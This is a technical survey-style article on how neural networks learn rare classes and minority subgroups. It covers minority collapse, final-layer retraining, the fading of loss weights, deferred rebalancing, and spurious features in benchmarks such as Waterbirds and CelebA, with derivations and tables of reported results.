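Both groups had reached 99% accuracy after iteration 40, so the choice of optimizer affected when the network learned the cars, not whether it did. In its review of related work, *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) also describes better results for minority groups early in training with Muon-type updates.

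In a small GPT-2 model, the difference lasted longer. The loss on the rarest 5% of tokens rose at first under all three optimizers. It then fell under AdamW and Muon, but under stochastic gradient descent it was still rising when the experiment ended.

A faster optimizer doesn't necessarily close the gap between common and rare classes. In preliminary runs with AdamW, Bachoc and colleagues found that the minority class still needed a similar percentage of extra training. So AdamW can reduce the total training a rare class needs, but a run that stops as soon as overall accuracy looks good still stops too early for that class.

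## Final-layer features under imbalance and when to rebalance

A network that eventually learns a rare class may still separate it less clearly in its final layers than it separates the common classes. Networks trained on classes of equal size provide a baseline for measuring this difference.

### Neural collapse with balanced classes

Let $h$ be an input's representation in a classifier's last hidden layer. The final layer has one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, here called its classifier vector, and the dot product $w_k \cdot h$ gives the class's score. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image classifier on seven balanced datasets, continuing long after the networks had stopped making training errors. Four changes, together called neural collapse, appeared in the last layers:

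- The representations of a class's training images converge to their average, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out at equal angles.
- Each classifier vector lines up with the mean of its class.
- The network ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

The angle follows from the fact that the centred means of equally large classes add up to zero. If there are $K$ of them, each of length 1, and every pair has the same cosine $c$, then

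$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_k m_k \Big\rVert^2 = K + K(K-1)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

Three classes are 120 degrees apart and ten classes about 96 degrees. No arrangement of $K$ vectors has wider equal angles.

Papyan and colleagues found that accuracy on new images tended to improve during this phase. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings where stronger collapse on the training data was associated with worse performance on test data or on a new task. Collapse removes differences within a class that a later task may depend on.

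### How rare classes merge

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied what imbalance does to this arrangement. Their model keeps only the final layer and treats the representation of every training example as a free variable, as if the earlier layers could produce any representation of limited size:

$$\min_{W,H}\ \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\mathcal{L}(Wh_{k,i},\,y_k)\quad\text{with}\quad \frac1K\sum_k\lVert w_k\rVert^2\le E_W,\quad \frac1K\sum_k\frac1{n_k}\sum_i\lVert h_{k,i}\rVert^2\le E_H.$$

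Here $n_k$ is the number of examples in class $k$, and the limits $E_W$ and $E_H$ replace weight decay. When the classes are the same size, the best solution is the arrangement found in neural collapse.

Fang and colleagues then solved the model numerically for a dataset with several large classes of one size and several small classes of another. As the imbalance ratio $R$ grew, the angles between the rare classes' classifier vectors shrank, reaching zero at a finite threshold $R_0$. Beyond this threshold, the rare classes share one classifier vector and so get equal probabilities for every input, which the researchers call minority collapse. Tighter limits on the weights and representations lower the threshold. The researchers proved that the vectors merge as $R$ goes to infinity, but they found the finite threshold only numerically.

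A simplified calculation shows why there can be a finite threshold. Take two rare classes, each with a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, and suppose the network has already ruled out the common classes. Separate their classifier vectors by moving them a distance $b$ in opposite directions, and separate their representations by moving them a distance $a$ along the same line. The right class then leads by $2ab$, which lowers the average loss by about $2\varepsilon ab$ when $a$ and $b$ are small. If weight decay costs $\lambda/2$ times each squared length, the total change is

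$$-2\varepsilon ab + \lambda(a^2+b^2),$$

which equals $2a^2(\lambda-\varepsilon)$ at the cheapest choice, $a=b$. Separating the classes pays only if $\varepsilon > \lambda$. Larger distances don't help below that point, because the benefit grows ever more slowly than the cost. With seven common classes and three rare ones, $\varepsilon = 1/(7R+3)$, so at $\lambda = 0.001$ the rare classes merge once $R$ passes about 142. Doubling $\lambda$ halves this threshold.

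Fang and colleagues looked for the effect in real networks by training VGG and ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The rare classes' vectors merged in both types of network once the imbalance was large enough. In a VGG network, the model predicted the threshold accurately, and stronger weight decay lowered the threshold. But a ResNet-18 with seven common classes reached full merging only at $R = 5{,}000$ on CIFAR-10 and $R = 3{,}000$ on FashionMNIST, with one or two images in each rare class. Full merging is therefore an extreme case, at least for this network.

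Another experiment kept five or six images in each rare class and increased the common classes from the same size to 1,000 times that size. Accuracy on the rare classes fell, so having few images can't be the only reason for the poor results on those classes.

### Angles at moderate imbalance

The arrangement changes gradually between equal angles and complete merging. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) describes it with a matrix $Z$ that has one column per training example. In each column, the entry for the right class is $1 - 1/K$ and every other entry is $-1/K$. The paper proves that in a model with free representations, the matrix of scores becomes proportional to $Z$ as the penalty on the weights vanishes, whatever the imbalance ratio. The dot products between classifier vectors are then proportional to the matrix square root of $ZZ^\top$.

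For two common classes and two rare ones, this gives a cosine between the rare classes' vectors of

$$\frac{s-2}{s+2}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{R+1}{2}}.$$

| Imbalance ratio | Angle between the two rare classes | Angle between the two common classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109° | 109° |
| 10 | 85° | 117° |
| 100 | 56° | 118° |
| 1,000 | 33° | 119° |

Without weight decay, the angle between the rare classes' vectors narrows steadily as the imbalance ratio grows, but doesn't reach zero at any finite ratio. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found that weight decay strongly affects how the vectors are arranged when classes are imbalanced, but not when they are balanced. At a ratio of 100, the common classes' vectors are 1.7 times as long as the rare ones', which tends to raise the common classes' scores.

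### Rebalancing only the classifier

If the final layer causes most of the errors on rare classes, retraining that layer should correct them. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, tested this on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet whose 1,000 classes have between 5 and 1,280 training images each. They trained a network for 90 epochs with natural sampling, in which every image is equally likely to appear. Then they froze everything except the final layer, reset that layer, and trained it for ten epochs with class-balanced sampling, in which every class is equally likely to appear. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set, grouped by the number of training images per class.

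| Training | Over 100 images | 20–100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sampling throughout | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Class-balanced sampling throughout | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Natural sampling, then retraining of all layers | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| Natural sampling, then retraining of the final layer | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |

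Accuracy on the rarest classes more than tripled without any change to the representation. Retraining every layer did worse in all three groups.

Some of the gain doesn't even require retraining. After natural sampling, larger classes tended to have longer classifier vectors. Dividing each vector by a power of its own length,

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert^{\tau}},$$

with $\tau$ between 0 and 1, raised overall accuracy to 49.4%. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean representation gave 47.3%. On iNaturalist 2018, a naturally imbalanced collection of 8,142 species, shortening the vectors raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 65.8% to 69.3%, with similar accuracy on common and rare species.

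Kang and colleagues found that natural sampling produced better representations than the alternatives. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that imbalance might not be an obstacle to learning good representations, because every network learned from the same imbalanced set of images, and no sampling scheme can supply the missing ones. Even after retraining, the rarest classes were 34.5 points behind the most common. A balanced dataset of the same size might still produce better features for the rarest classes.

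A new final layer also can't recover a distinction that the representation has lost. In the simplified calculation above, the separation $a$ between the representations and the separation $b$ between the classifier vectors disappear together. Retraining the final layer worked on ImageNet-LT, which has an imbalance ratio of 256, and this shows that the network's representation still separated many of the rare classes.

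### Why loss weights can fade

Another common remedy, reweighting, multiplies the loss on rare examples by a number above 1. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) tested this on networks trained to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear effect in networks without weight decay. The effect also faded in a language model learning to recognize paraphrases.

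The reason is that a network that classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its scores. Let the margin $m$ be the right class's score minus the highest other score. For large margins, the cross-entropy loss is about $e^{-m}$, and a weight of $c$ changes it to

$$c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln c)}.$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the margin. That matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 500.

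Consider a linear classifier with slope $w$, a common example at position 0 and a rare one at position 1. The two margins add up to $w$, and the weighted gradients balance when the rare example's margin is larger by $\ln c$. The boundary between the classes then lies at

$$\frac12 - \frac{\ln c}{2w}.$$

With $c = 100$, the boundary is at 0.27 when the slope is 10 and at 0.48 when it is 100. As the slope keeps growing, the effect of any weight fades and the boundary approaches the midpoint. This is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the theory of this fading to nonlinear networks that can separate their training data.

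Weight decay limits the growth of the scores, so a class weight can have a lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay partly restored the effect of class weights, whereas dropout did not. How much a class weight affects the model then depends on the weight-decay setting, so the two are hard to choose separately.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated these tests and again found that the effect of importance weighting faded in image classifiers. On artificial data that a straight line could separate, weight decay made little difference to the boundary after 10,000 epochs. When the classes overlapped, whether importance weighting had a lasting effect depended on whether the model had the right form for the data. The fading result thus applies to long training on data that the network can fit perfectly, and doesn't imply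 that reweighting is useless in shorter or regularized runs.

### Resampling and larger margins

Oversampling by copying examples doesn't change which ones lie nearest to the boundary, so in the long-run theory its effect fades too. Removing examples from the common class can have a lasting effect because it may remove the ones nearest to the boundary.

Over a realistic length of training, however, resampling and reweighting can behave differently. Suppose a rare class makes up 1% of the data, each step uses one example, and every rare example has a gradient of length 1. Giving the class a weight of 50 produces a gradient of length 50 in 1% of the steps. Sampling it half the time produces a gradient of length 1 in half of the steps. The average contribution is 0.5 either way, but the mean squared length is 25 with reweighting and 0.5 with resampling. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting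 for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) analyses simple cases and finds that this difference affects which minima training can stay near. Occasional large steps can push the weights out of a good minimum even if the average gradient there is zero. Resampling also did better in the paper's experiments on regression, classification and reinforcement learning.

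A different approach changes the loss so that rare classes need larger margins. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) introduces the vector-scaling loss, which for two classes has the form

$$\log\left(1+e^{\iota_y}\,e^{-\delta_y m}\right).$$

The term $\iota_y$ shifts the margin by a fixed amount, so its effect fades as the scores grow, like that of a loss weight. The factor $\delta_y$ multiplies the margin, so its effect persists. If it is 0.5 for the rare class and 1 for the common one, the rare class needs twice the margin to reach the same loss, however large the scores become. The same work proves that in linear models this factor leads to a decision boundary with a larger margin for the rare class.

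The factor can backfire under extreme imbalance. *Ultra-imbalanced classification guided by statistical information* (2024) points out that rare examples are then likely to have negative margins, meaning the network misclassifies them. A factor below 1 reduces the loss on these examples, so training does less to correct the errors.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes a loss that decreases polynomially, and so more slowly than an exponential one. In the example above, if the loss falls as $1/m$, a weight of 100 makes the rare example's margin ten times the common example's at any slope, so the effect of the weight lasts.

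Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, derived how much larger the margin should be. For two classes with $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples and margins $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the main part of their upper bound on test error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}.$$

Moving the boundary keeps $\gamma_1+\gamma_2$ fixed, and the bound is then smallest when each margin is proportional to $n_j^{-1/4}$. So a class with a hundredth as many examples as another should have a margin about 3.2 times as large. A loss based on this rule lowered the error on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 from 29.6% to 26.7%.

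### Deferred rebalancing

Cao and colleagues also tested when rebalancing should begin. They trained ResNet-32 on imbalanced photographs for 200 epochs, using the ordinary loss until the learning rate dropped sharply at epoch 160, and then began reweighting or resampling the classes. The table gives errors on balanced test data for training sets with an imbalance ratio of 100. In the "gradual" datasets, class sizes fall steadily from the largest to the smallest. In the "two sizes" dataset, half the classes are large and half are small.

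| Method | CIFAR-10, gradual | CIFAR-10, two sizes | CIFAR-100, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rebalancing | 29.6% | 36.7% | 61.7% |
| Reweighting from the start | 27.6% | 38.1% | 66.0% |
| Resampling from the start | 29.5% | 38.1% | 66.6% |
| Deferred reweighting | 25.1% | 28.4% | 59.3% |
| Deferred resampling | 25.5% | 28.0% | 59.7% |

Rebalancing from the start often made results worse, while deferring it improved them in every case. The versions that rebalanced from the start used weights from an earlier method, so differences in the weights may explain part of the gap. On iNaturalist 2018, deferred reweighting lowered the error from 42.9% to 36.3%.

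To see why deferral helped, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on the networks' representations just before the learning rate dropped, using balanced data the networks had not seen. Probes trained on representations from ordinary training had the lowest error, although the reweighted and resampled networks had similar or slightly better test accuracy at that point. After the drop, the smaller steps mostly adjusted the boundaries between classes. The researchers say they don't have a full theoretical explanation.

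Deferring rebalancing gives better features, but accuracy on rare classes can be very low at first because the early phase still has the gradient competition described in the previous section. The switch can also be gradual. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, moving gradually from natural to class-balanced sampling gave 47.2% accuracy on ImageNet-LT, better than using either kind of sampling throughout.

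### Adding low-resource languages late

A model can memorize scarce translation data before it has finished learning from the rest. Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, using 41 million English-to-French examples and 610,000 English-to-Romanian examples. They trained one set of models on a fixed mixture of the two throughout. They trained another set on French alone for 400,000 steps and then on a mixture for 50,000, resetting the optimizer and learning-rate schedule in between. They tried many mixing proportions for each design.

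Starting with French gave a lower Romanian loss than any fixed mixture while keeping much of the French performance, even though the best of these models saw less Romanian text. Resetting the optimizer and learning rate during fixed-mixture training didn't produce the same gain. Results were similar for Hindi, which is less closely related to French than Romanian is. But starting with French didn't help for Chinese, for which there were 26 million examples.

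Choi and colleagues attribute the benefit to two causes. The French phase gives the model a better starting point for Romanian, and the short final phase can use a high share of Romanian without repeating it so often that the model overfits. Stronger dropout did not reproduce the benefit. The final mixture still needed French, because training on Romanian alone caused overfitting and forgetting of French, and gave worse results even on Romanian. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) cites related evidence that mixed multilingual training can do better than adapting to a target language in a separate stage.

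The researchers then trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English, Hindi, Gujarati, Swahili and Gaelic. English had 16,745 times as much text as Gaelic. The baseline sampled language $i$ with probability proportional to $D_i^{1/\tau}$, where $D_i$ is the number of characters of text in that language. Setting $\tau = 3.33$ raises Gaelic's share from about 0.006% to 4%. Training on English first and then on this mixture gave the best result in four of the five languages, with the largest gains in Gujarati, Swahili and Gaelic.

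When Choi and colleagues fixed the total training time of a smaller model, a longer English phase before the switch helped the three smallest languages but harmed Hindi and English. Hindi had enough text to benefit from more training, and English had less time to recover after the learning rate was reset.

### Uneven exposure before learning facts

In the early phase of the translation experiments, the model learns skills that it can reuse for the rare language. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a related benefit when all the examples are equally difficult. They trained a 44-million-parameter language model on short biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the wording changed every time, so the model had to learn the facts rather than particular sentences.

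The model first learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then plateaued at the level achievable from these frequencies alone. It learned facts about particular people only after the plateau. When training covered everyone equally, the plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns it needed to connect a name with the stored facts. When the researchers trained a new model from scratch but gave it the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

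The frequency of the $i$-th most common person was proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. Everyone is equally common at $\alpha = 0$, and larger values increase the imbalance. The plateau was shortest at $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. With 64,000 people and $\alpha = 0.7$, the most common 10% of people account for about half of the biographies. Their facts repeat often enough for the model to learn that names predict attributes, and the attention patterns it develops also work for everyone else.

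After the plateau, the same imbalance slows learning. The final test weights every person equally, but the rarest person in this example appears only about 31% as often as under equal exposure. More exposure to people whose facts the model has already learned adds little. The best fixed $\alpha$ was higher when training was short or there were many people, because the plateau then took up more of the run.

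Changing the distribution during training avoids much of this trade-off. When there were many people, training first on a subset of them and later on everyone equally stored more knowledge than any fixed distribution the researchers tried. If the subset is too small, the model memorizes those people without developing attention patterns that work for others. Most of these experiments used one random seed. A single switch may work less well on ordinary text, which mixes many tasks that may reach their plateaus at different times.

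## Rare subgroups and misleading features

The earlier example of birds over land and water resembles a standard test called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background, and the rest form the rare subgroups.

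| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Labeling every image "landbird" would be correct for 77% of these images. Using the background alone would be correct for 95%, which is more accurate than a network that uses only the bird and classifies 90% of images correctly.

The background remains useful even when a network also uses the bird's appearance. On land, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1, so the best guess for a bird on land is "waterbird" only if its appearance is more than 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. If all four groups were the same size, any ratio above 1 would be enough. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off between test loss and reliance on a spurious feature, which implies that some reliance can improve predictions on data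 like the training set.

Accuracy suffers most on the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, weighting each group by its share of the training set, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%.

### Less gradient for the core feature

A small linear model shows how learning the background slows the learning of the bird. Let the core input $c$ and the spurious input $s$ each be $+1$ or $-1$. The label $y$ always equals $c$, and $s$ equals the label in 95% of examples. The model predicts $\hat y = ac + bs$ and trains on squared error, so the push on the core weight $a$ is proportional to

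$$\mathbb{E}[(y-\hat y)\,c] = 1 - a - 0.9\,b,$$

where 0.9 is the correlation between the two inputs. With both weights at zero, the push is 1. Now suppose the model learns the spurious feature first and reaches the best prediction from that feature alone, $b = 0.9$. The push on $a$ is then only 0.19.

The matching examples now have an error of 0.1 and together contribute 0.095 to the push. The counterexamples have an error of 1.9 and contribute the other 0.095, so half of the remaining push comes from one example in twenty. If the spurious feature matched 99% of labels, 4% of the original push would remain. At 100%, nothing would remain, because no example would distinguish the two features. The percentages are the same for cross-entropy loss.

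### Exact dynamics with two subgroups

Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, solve the training of a linear classifier on two subgroups. Each subgroup is a Gaussian cloud of inputs in $d$ dimensions. The clouds have centres $\pm v/\sqrt d$, variances $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$, and shares $\rho$ and $1-\rho$ of the data. Each also has its own labelling rule, or teacher: the label is the sign of $\bar w_\pm\cdot x$. The classifier predicts $\hat y = w\cdot x/\sqrt d$ and sees each example once, with the update

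$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt d}\,(y-\hat y)\,x.$$

When $d$ is large, the random fluctuations average out, and four numbers describe the classifier's progress:

$$M = \frac{w\cdot v}{d},\qquad R_\pm = \frac{w\cdot\bar w_\pm}{d},\qquad Q = \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{d}.$$

$M$ measures alignment with the direction that separates the subgroups, $R_+$ and $R_-$ measure alignment with the two teachers, and $Q$ is the squared size of the weights. Jain and colleagues prove that these numbers follow differential equations with exact solutions. Time $t$ is the number of examples divided by $d$.

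If one subgroup has mostly positive labels and the other mostly negative ones, the direction between them is a spurious feature. The classifier learns this direction and the teachers on the timescales

$$\tau_M = \frac{1}{\eta(S+\bar\Delta)},\qquad \tau_R = \frac{1}{\eta\bar\Delta},$$

where $S = \lVert v\rVert^2/d$ and $\bar\Delta = \rho\Delta_+ + (1-\rho)\Delta_-$. In one of the paper's cases, both subgroups have the same teacher, $S = 16$, both variances are 0.1 and $\eta = 0.5$. The spurious feature alone predicts 90% of the labels. The timescales are 0.12 and 20, which in 1,000 dimensions means about 120 examples and 20,000 examples. The classifier first lines up almost perfectly with the spurious direction, because the inputs vary most along it, and only later turns towards the teacher.

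### How the favoured group can switch

Another of the paper's cases puts both subgroups at the origin, so no direction separates them. The common group makes up 80% of the data and has variance 0.1, while the rare group has variance 1. The teachers have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and $\eta = 0.1$. The expected squared error on each group is

$$\epsilon_\pm = 1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{2\Delta_\pm}{\pi}}\,R_\pm + \Delta_\pm Q.$$

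Starting from zero weights, $R_+$ and $R_-$ approach 1.23 and 1.22 on a timescale of 36, and $Q$ approaches 1.62. Putting the exact solutions into the formula gives these errors:

| Time | Squared size $Q$ | Error, common group | Error, rare group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 35 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 85 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 1.61 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

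At first the rare group's error falls about three times as fast as the common group's, because the rare group's inputs are larger. Its error later rises because the weights grow too large for that group. The best value of $Q$ for a single group is $2/(\pi\Delta)$, which is 0.64 for the rare group and 6.4 for the common one. Once $Q$ passes 0.64, further growth helps the common group and harms the rare one. Between time 85 and the end of training, the average error over all the data falls only from 0.568 to 0.565, so a researcher who tracked only the average would miss the rising error on the rare group.

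With a small learning rate, the classifier eventually favours the group with the larger product of share and standard deviation. Here that is the common group, with a product of 0.25 compared with 0.20 for the rare one. If the groups also have different centres, another stage can come before these two. In that stage the classifier favours the group whose labels are easiest to predict from the spurious direction, so the favoured group can change twice.

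The switch in the table concerns squared error. Accuracy counts only whether the classifier gets the sign of a label right, which depends only on the angle between its weights and the teacher's. Since $R_+$ is always larger than $R_-$, accuracy is slightly higher on the common group throughout training. But when Jain and colleagues trained nonlinear networks on artificial data with separated groups, the group with the lower error rate switched twice. In CelebA, the group with the higher accuracy switched for some pairs of attributes but not for several others. In the artificial data, weight decay changed which group did better at the end of training, as the theory implies, because smaller weights suit the group with the higher variance.

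### Finding minority groups early

If a network learns the background first, its early outputs should reveal which images have an unusual background. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove this for a two-layer network whose inputs are the sum of a core feature $v_c$, a spurious feature $v_s$ and noise. Early in training, the contributions of the two features towards class $c$ are proportional to

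$$\lVert v_c\rVert^2\, n_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert v_s\rVert^2\,(n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}),$$

where $n_c$ is the size of the class, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of its examples with the spurious feature, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number in the other class.

In Waterbirds, this affects the two rare subgroups differently. Suppose the bird and the background are equally strong features. For a waterbird on land, the bird contributes 1,113 units towards "waterbird" and the background contributes 3,442 towards "landbird", so the early output is wrong. For a landbird on water, the bird contributes 3,682 units towards "landbird" and the background only 873 towards "waterbird", so the early output is right. The 56 waterbirds on land are at a greater disadvantage because both their class and their background within that class are rare.

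Yang and colleagues also show that, a little later in training, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt2\,R_s/R_c$ for examples in a majority group, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the noise-to-signal ratios of the spurious and core features. If the spurious feature's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the bound is about 0.14, on a scale where the labels are $\pm1$. The bound applies to one early moment, so the network may still learn the core feature later.

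The SPARE method clusters the network's outputs for each class during the first few epochs, then samples small clusters more often. It needs no group labels. On part of ImageNet, where nobody had identified the groups beforehand, it achieved up to 23.2% higher accuracy on minority groups than other methods that infer groups.

The loss gives similar information. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse a simplified network in which a share $\alpha$ of the examples have the matching spurious feature. They prove that the network learns the spurious feature faster if

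$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features. For a while, the expected loss is then below $\ln 2$ (the loss of an even guess) on the majority and above it on the minority. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core one.

This result also means a high loss can come from an unusual background as well as from a bird that is hard to recognize, so a curriculum that sorts images by loss would partly sort them by background. To separate the two kinds of difficulty, Fazla and Hashemi train one network with extra weight on the examples it already fits best, so that it learns mainly the spurious feature. They then train a second network to learn what the first does not, and record each network's average loss on every image.

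If a method identifies groups from a network's behavior early in training, its results depend on when it measures that behavior. Jain and colleagues point out that the changing preferences in their model could confound such methods.

### Is the core feature missing or underused?

Poor accuracy on waterbirds over land could mean that the network never learned to recognize the birds, or that it recognizes them but gives more weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on their version of Waterbirds scored 73.8% on the worst group with ordinary backgrounds and 93.7% without them. Even a network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%.

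They then retrained only the final layer, as Kang and colleagues did for rare classes, but on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every subgroup. The table gives accuracy before and after retraining.

| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour in CelebA | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
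| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The networks had therefore learned much more about the core features than their original predictions suggested. The average fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, and the spurious feature had been helping predictions in the large groups.

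These networks had all started from pretrained weights, which may already have contained the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, which determined the label. When the top half also matched the label in every training image, accuracy on the worst group was 0%. A new linear classifier trained on the final representation could still recognize the bottom half well if it showed a digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the top half matched the label in 99% or 95% of images, the classifier could recognize all three kinds of picture. So the core feature can be unrecoverable from the final representation if it is much harder to learn than the spurious one and there are no counterexamples.

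### What determines the quality of the features

Some training methods use group labels from the start. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), for example, minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods produce better features in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with ordinary training. After the researchers retrained each network's final layer on balanced data, it was 90.0% with group DRO and 91.1% with ordinary training. Across six datasets, no group-based method beat ordinary training by more than 1–2 points after this step, so most of their benefit comes from how the final layer weights the features.

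Weight decay had a similar effect. On CelebA, training without it gave the lowest worst-group accuracy of any setting, about 5 points below the best, but the highest after retraining the final layer.

The architecture and pretraining mattered much more. A large ConvNeXt network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet reached 97.2% on Waterbirds after its final layer was retrained. A pretrained ResNet-50 reached 88.2% when only a new final layer was trained on Waterbirds, and training its features on Waterbirds as well raised this only to 92.9%. Waterbirds is therefore a weak test of what a network learns from imbalanced data, since most of the useful features can come from pretraining.

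ResNet-50s that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and on a set of satellite images, even with a retrained final layer. The satellite task, which has 62 types of land use, was also hard for pretrained networks. The best result in the worst region was 50.6%.

### Larger models and memorized exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that making a network larger can increase its error on the worst group, even though a larger network might have room to learn both the bird and the background. They trained ResNet-10 networks of different widths on CelebA, weighting the loss so that every group had equal influence. Wider networks had better average accuracy, but error on the worst group rose from 25.6% in the narrowest network to over 60% in those that fitted all the training data.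 Without this weighting, performance on the worst group was poor at every size.

One explanation is that a large network can fit every training image by memorizing exceptions, and training tends to find the solution with the fewest. In Waterbirds, a rule based on the background has 240 exceptions. If the bird is hard to identify in 10% of images, a rule based on the bird has about 480. Memorizing an example requires larger weights, and gradient descent on a linear classifier tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, so it tends to learn the background rule. Weighting the loss does not change the number of exceptions.

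Removing majority examples changes the worst-group error. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the images. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, and larger networks now did better than small ones.

When larger models do worse on rare subgroups, the features they learn don't seem to be the cause. In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, the pretrained models with the best average accuracy, including very large ones, also tended to have the best worst-group accuracy once their final layers were retrained.

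### Recent tests of both remedies

Fazla and Hashemi provide newer evidence on retraining the final layer and on training with fewer, better balanced examples. They compared networks trained on all the data with networks trained on a tenth of it. They chose that tenth at random, at random but with balanced groups, or using their two difficulty scores, which don't require group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

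| Dataset | All data | All data, new final layer | Random tenth | Balanced tenth | Tenth chosen by scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 92.1% | 62.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 74.2% | 1.8% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 75.2% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 77.5% | 51.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

The balanced tenth beat the full dataset in three of the four cases, while the random tenth did worse in all four. The gain therefore comes from the balance, not the smaller size, which supports the 2020 result on removing majority examples. The exception is MetaShift, a set of everyday photographs, where losing data seems to have hurt more than balancing helped.

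A new final layer worked about as well as the other remedies on Waterbirds, but on UrbanCars-B, a set of car pictures, it was almost 7 points behind training on the selected tenth. The gap on MetaShift was about 4 points, with a spread of 2 points between runs. On the coloured digits, where the colour matched 99.5% of the labels, the gap was 9 points. However, the figure for the new final layer there comes from earlier work and may reflect a different set-up.

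These gaps suggest that better balanced data can improve the earlier layers too, so in some cases underuse of the core feature was probably not the only problem. The gaps don't show that the feature was missing, because the new final layers were also trained on different images. Training new final layers for both kinds of network on the same balanced images would separate the effect of the features from the effect of the data used to train the final layers.
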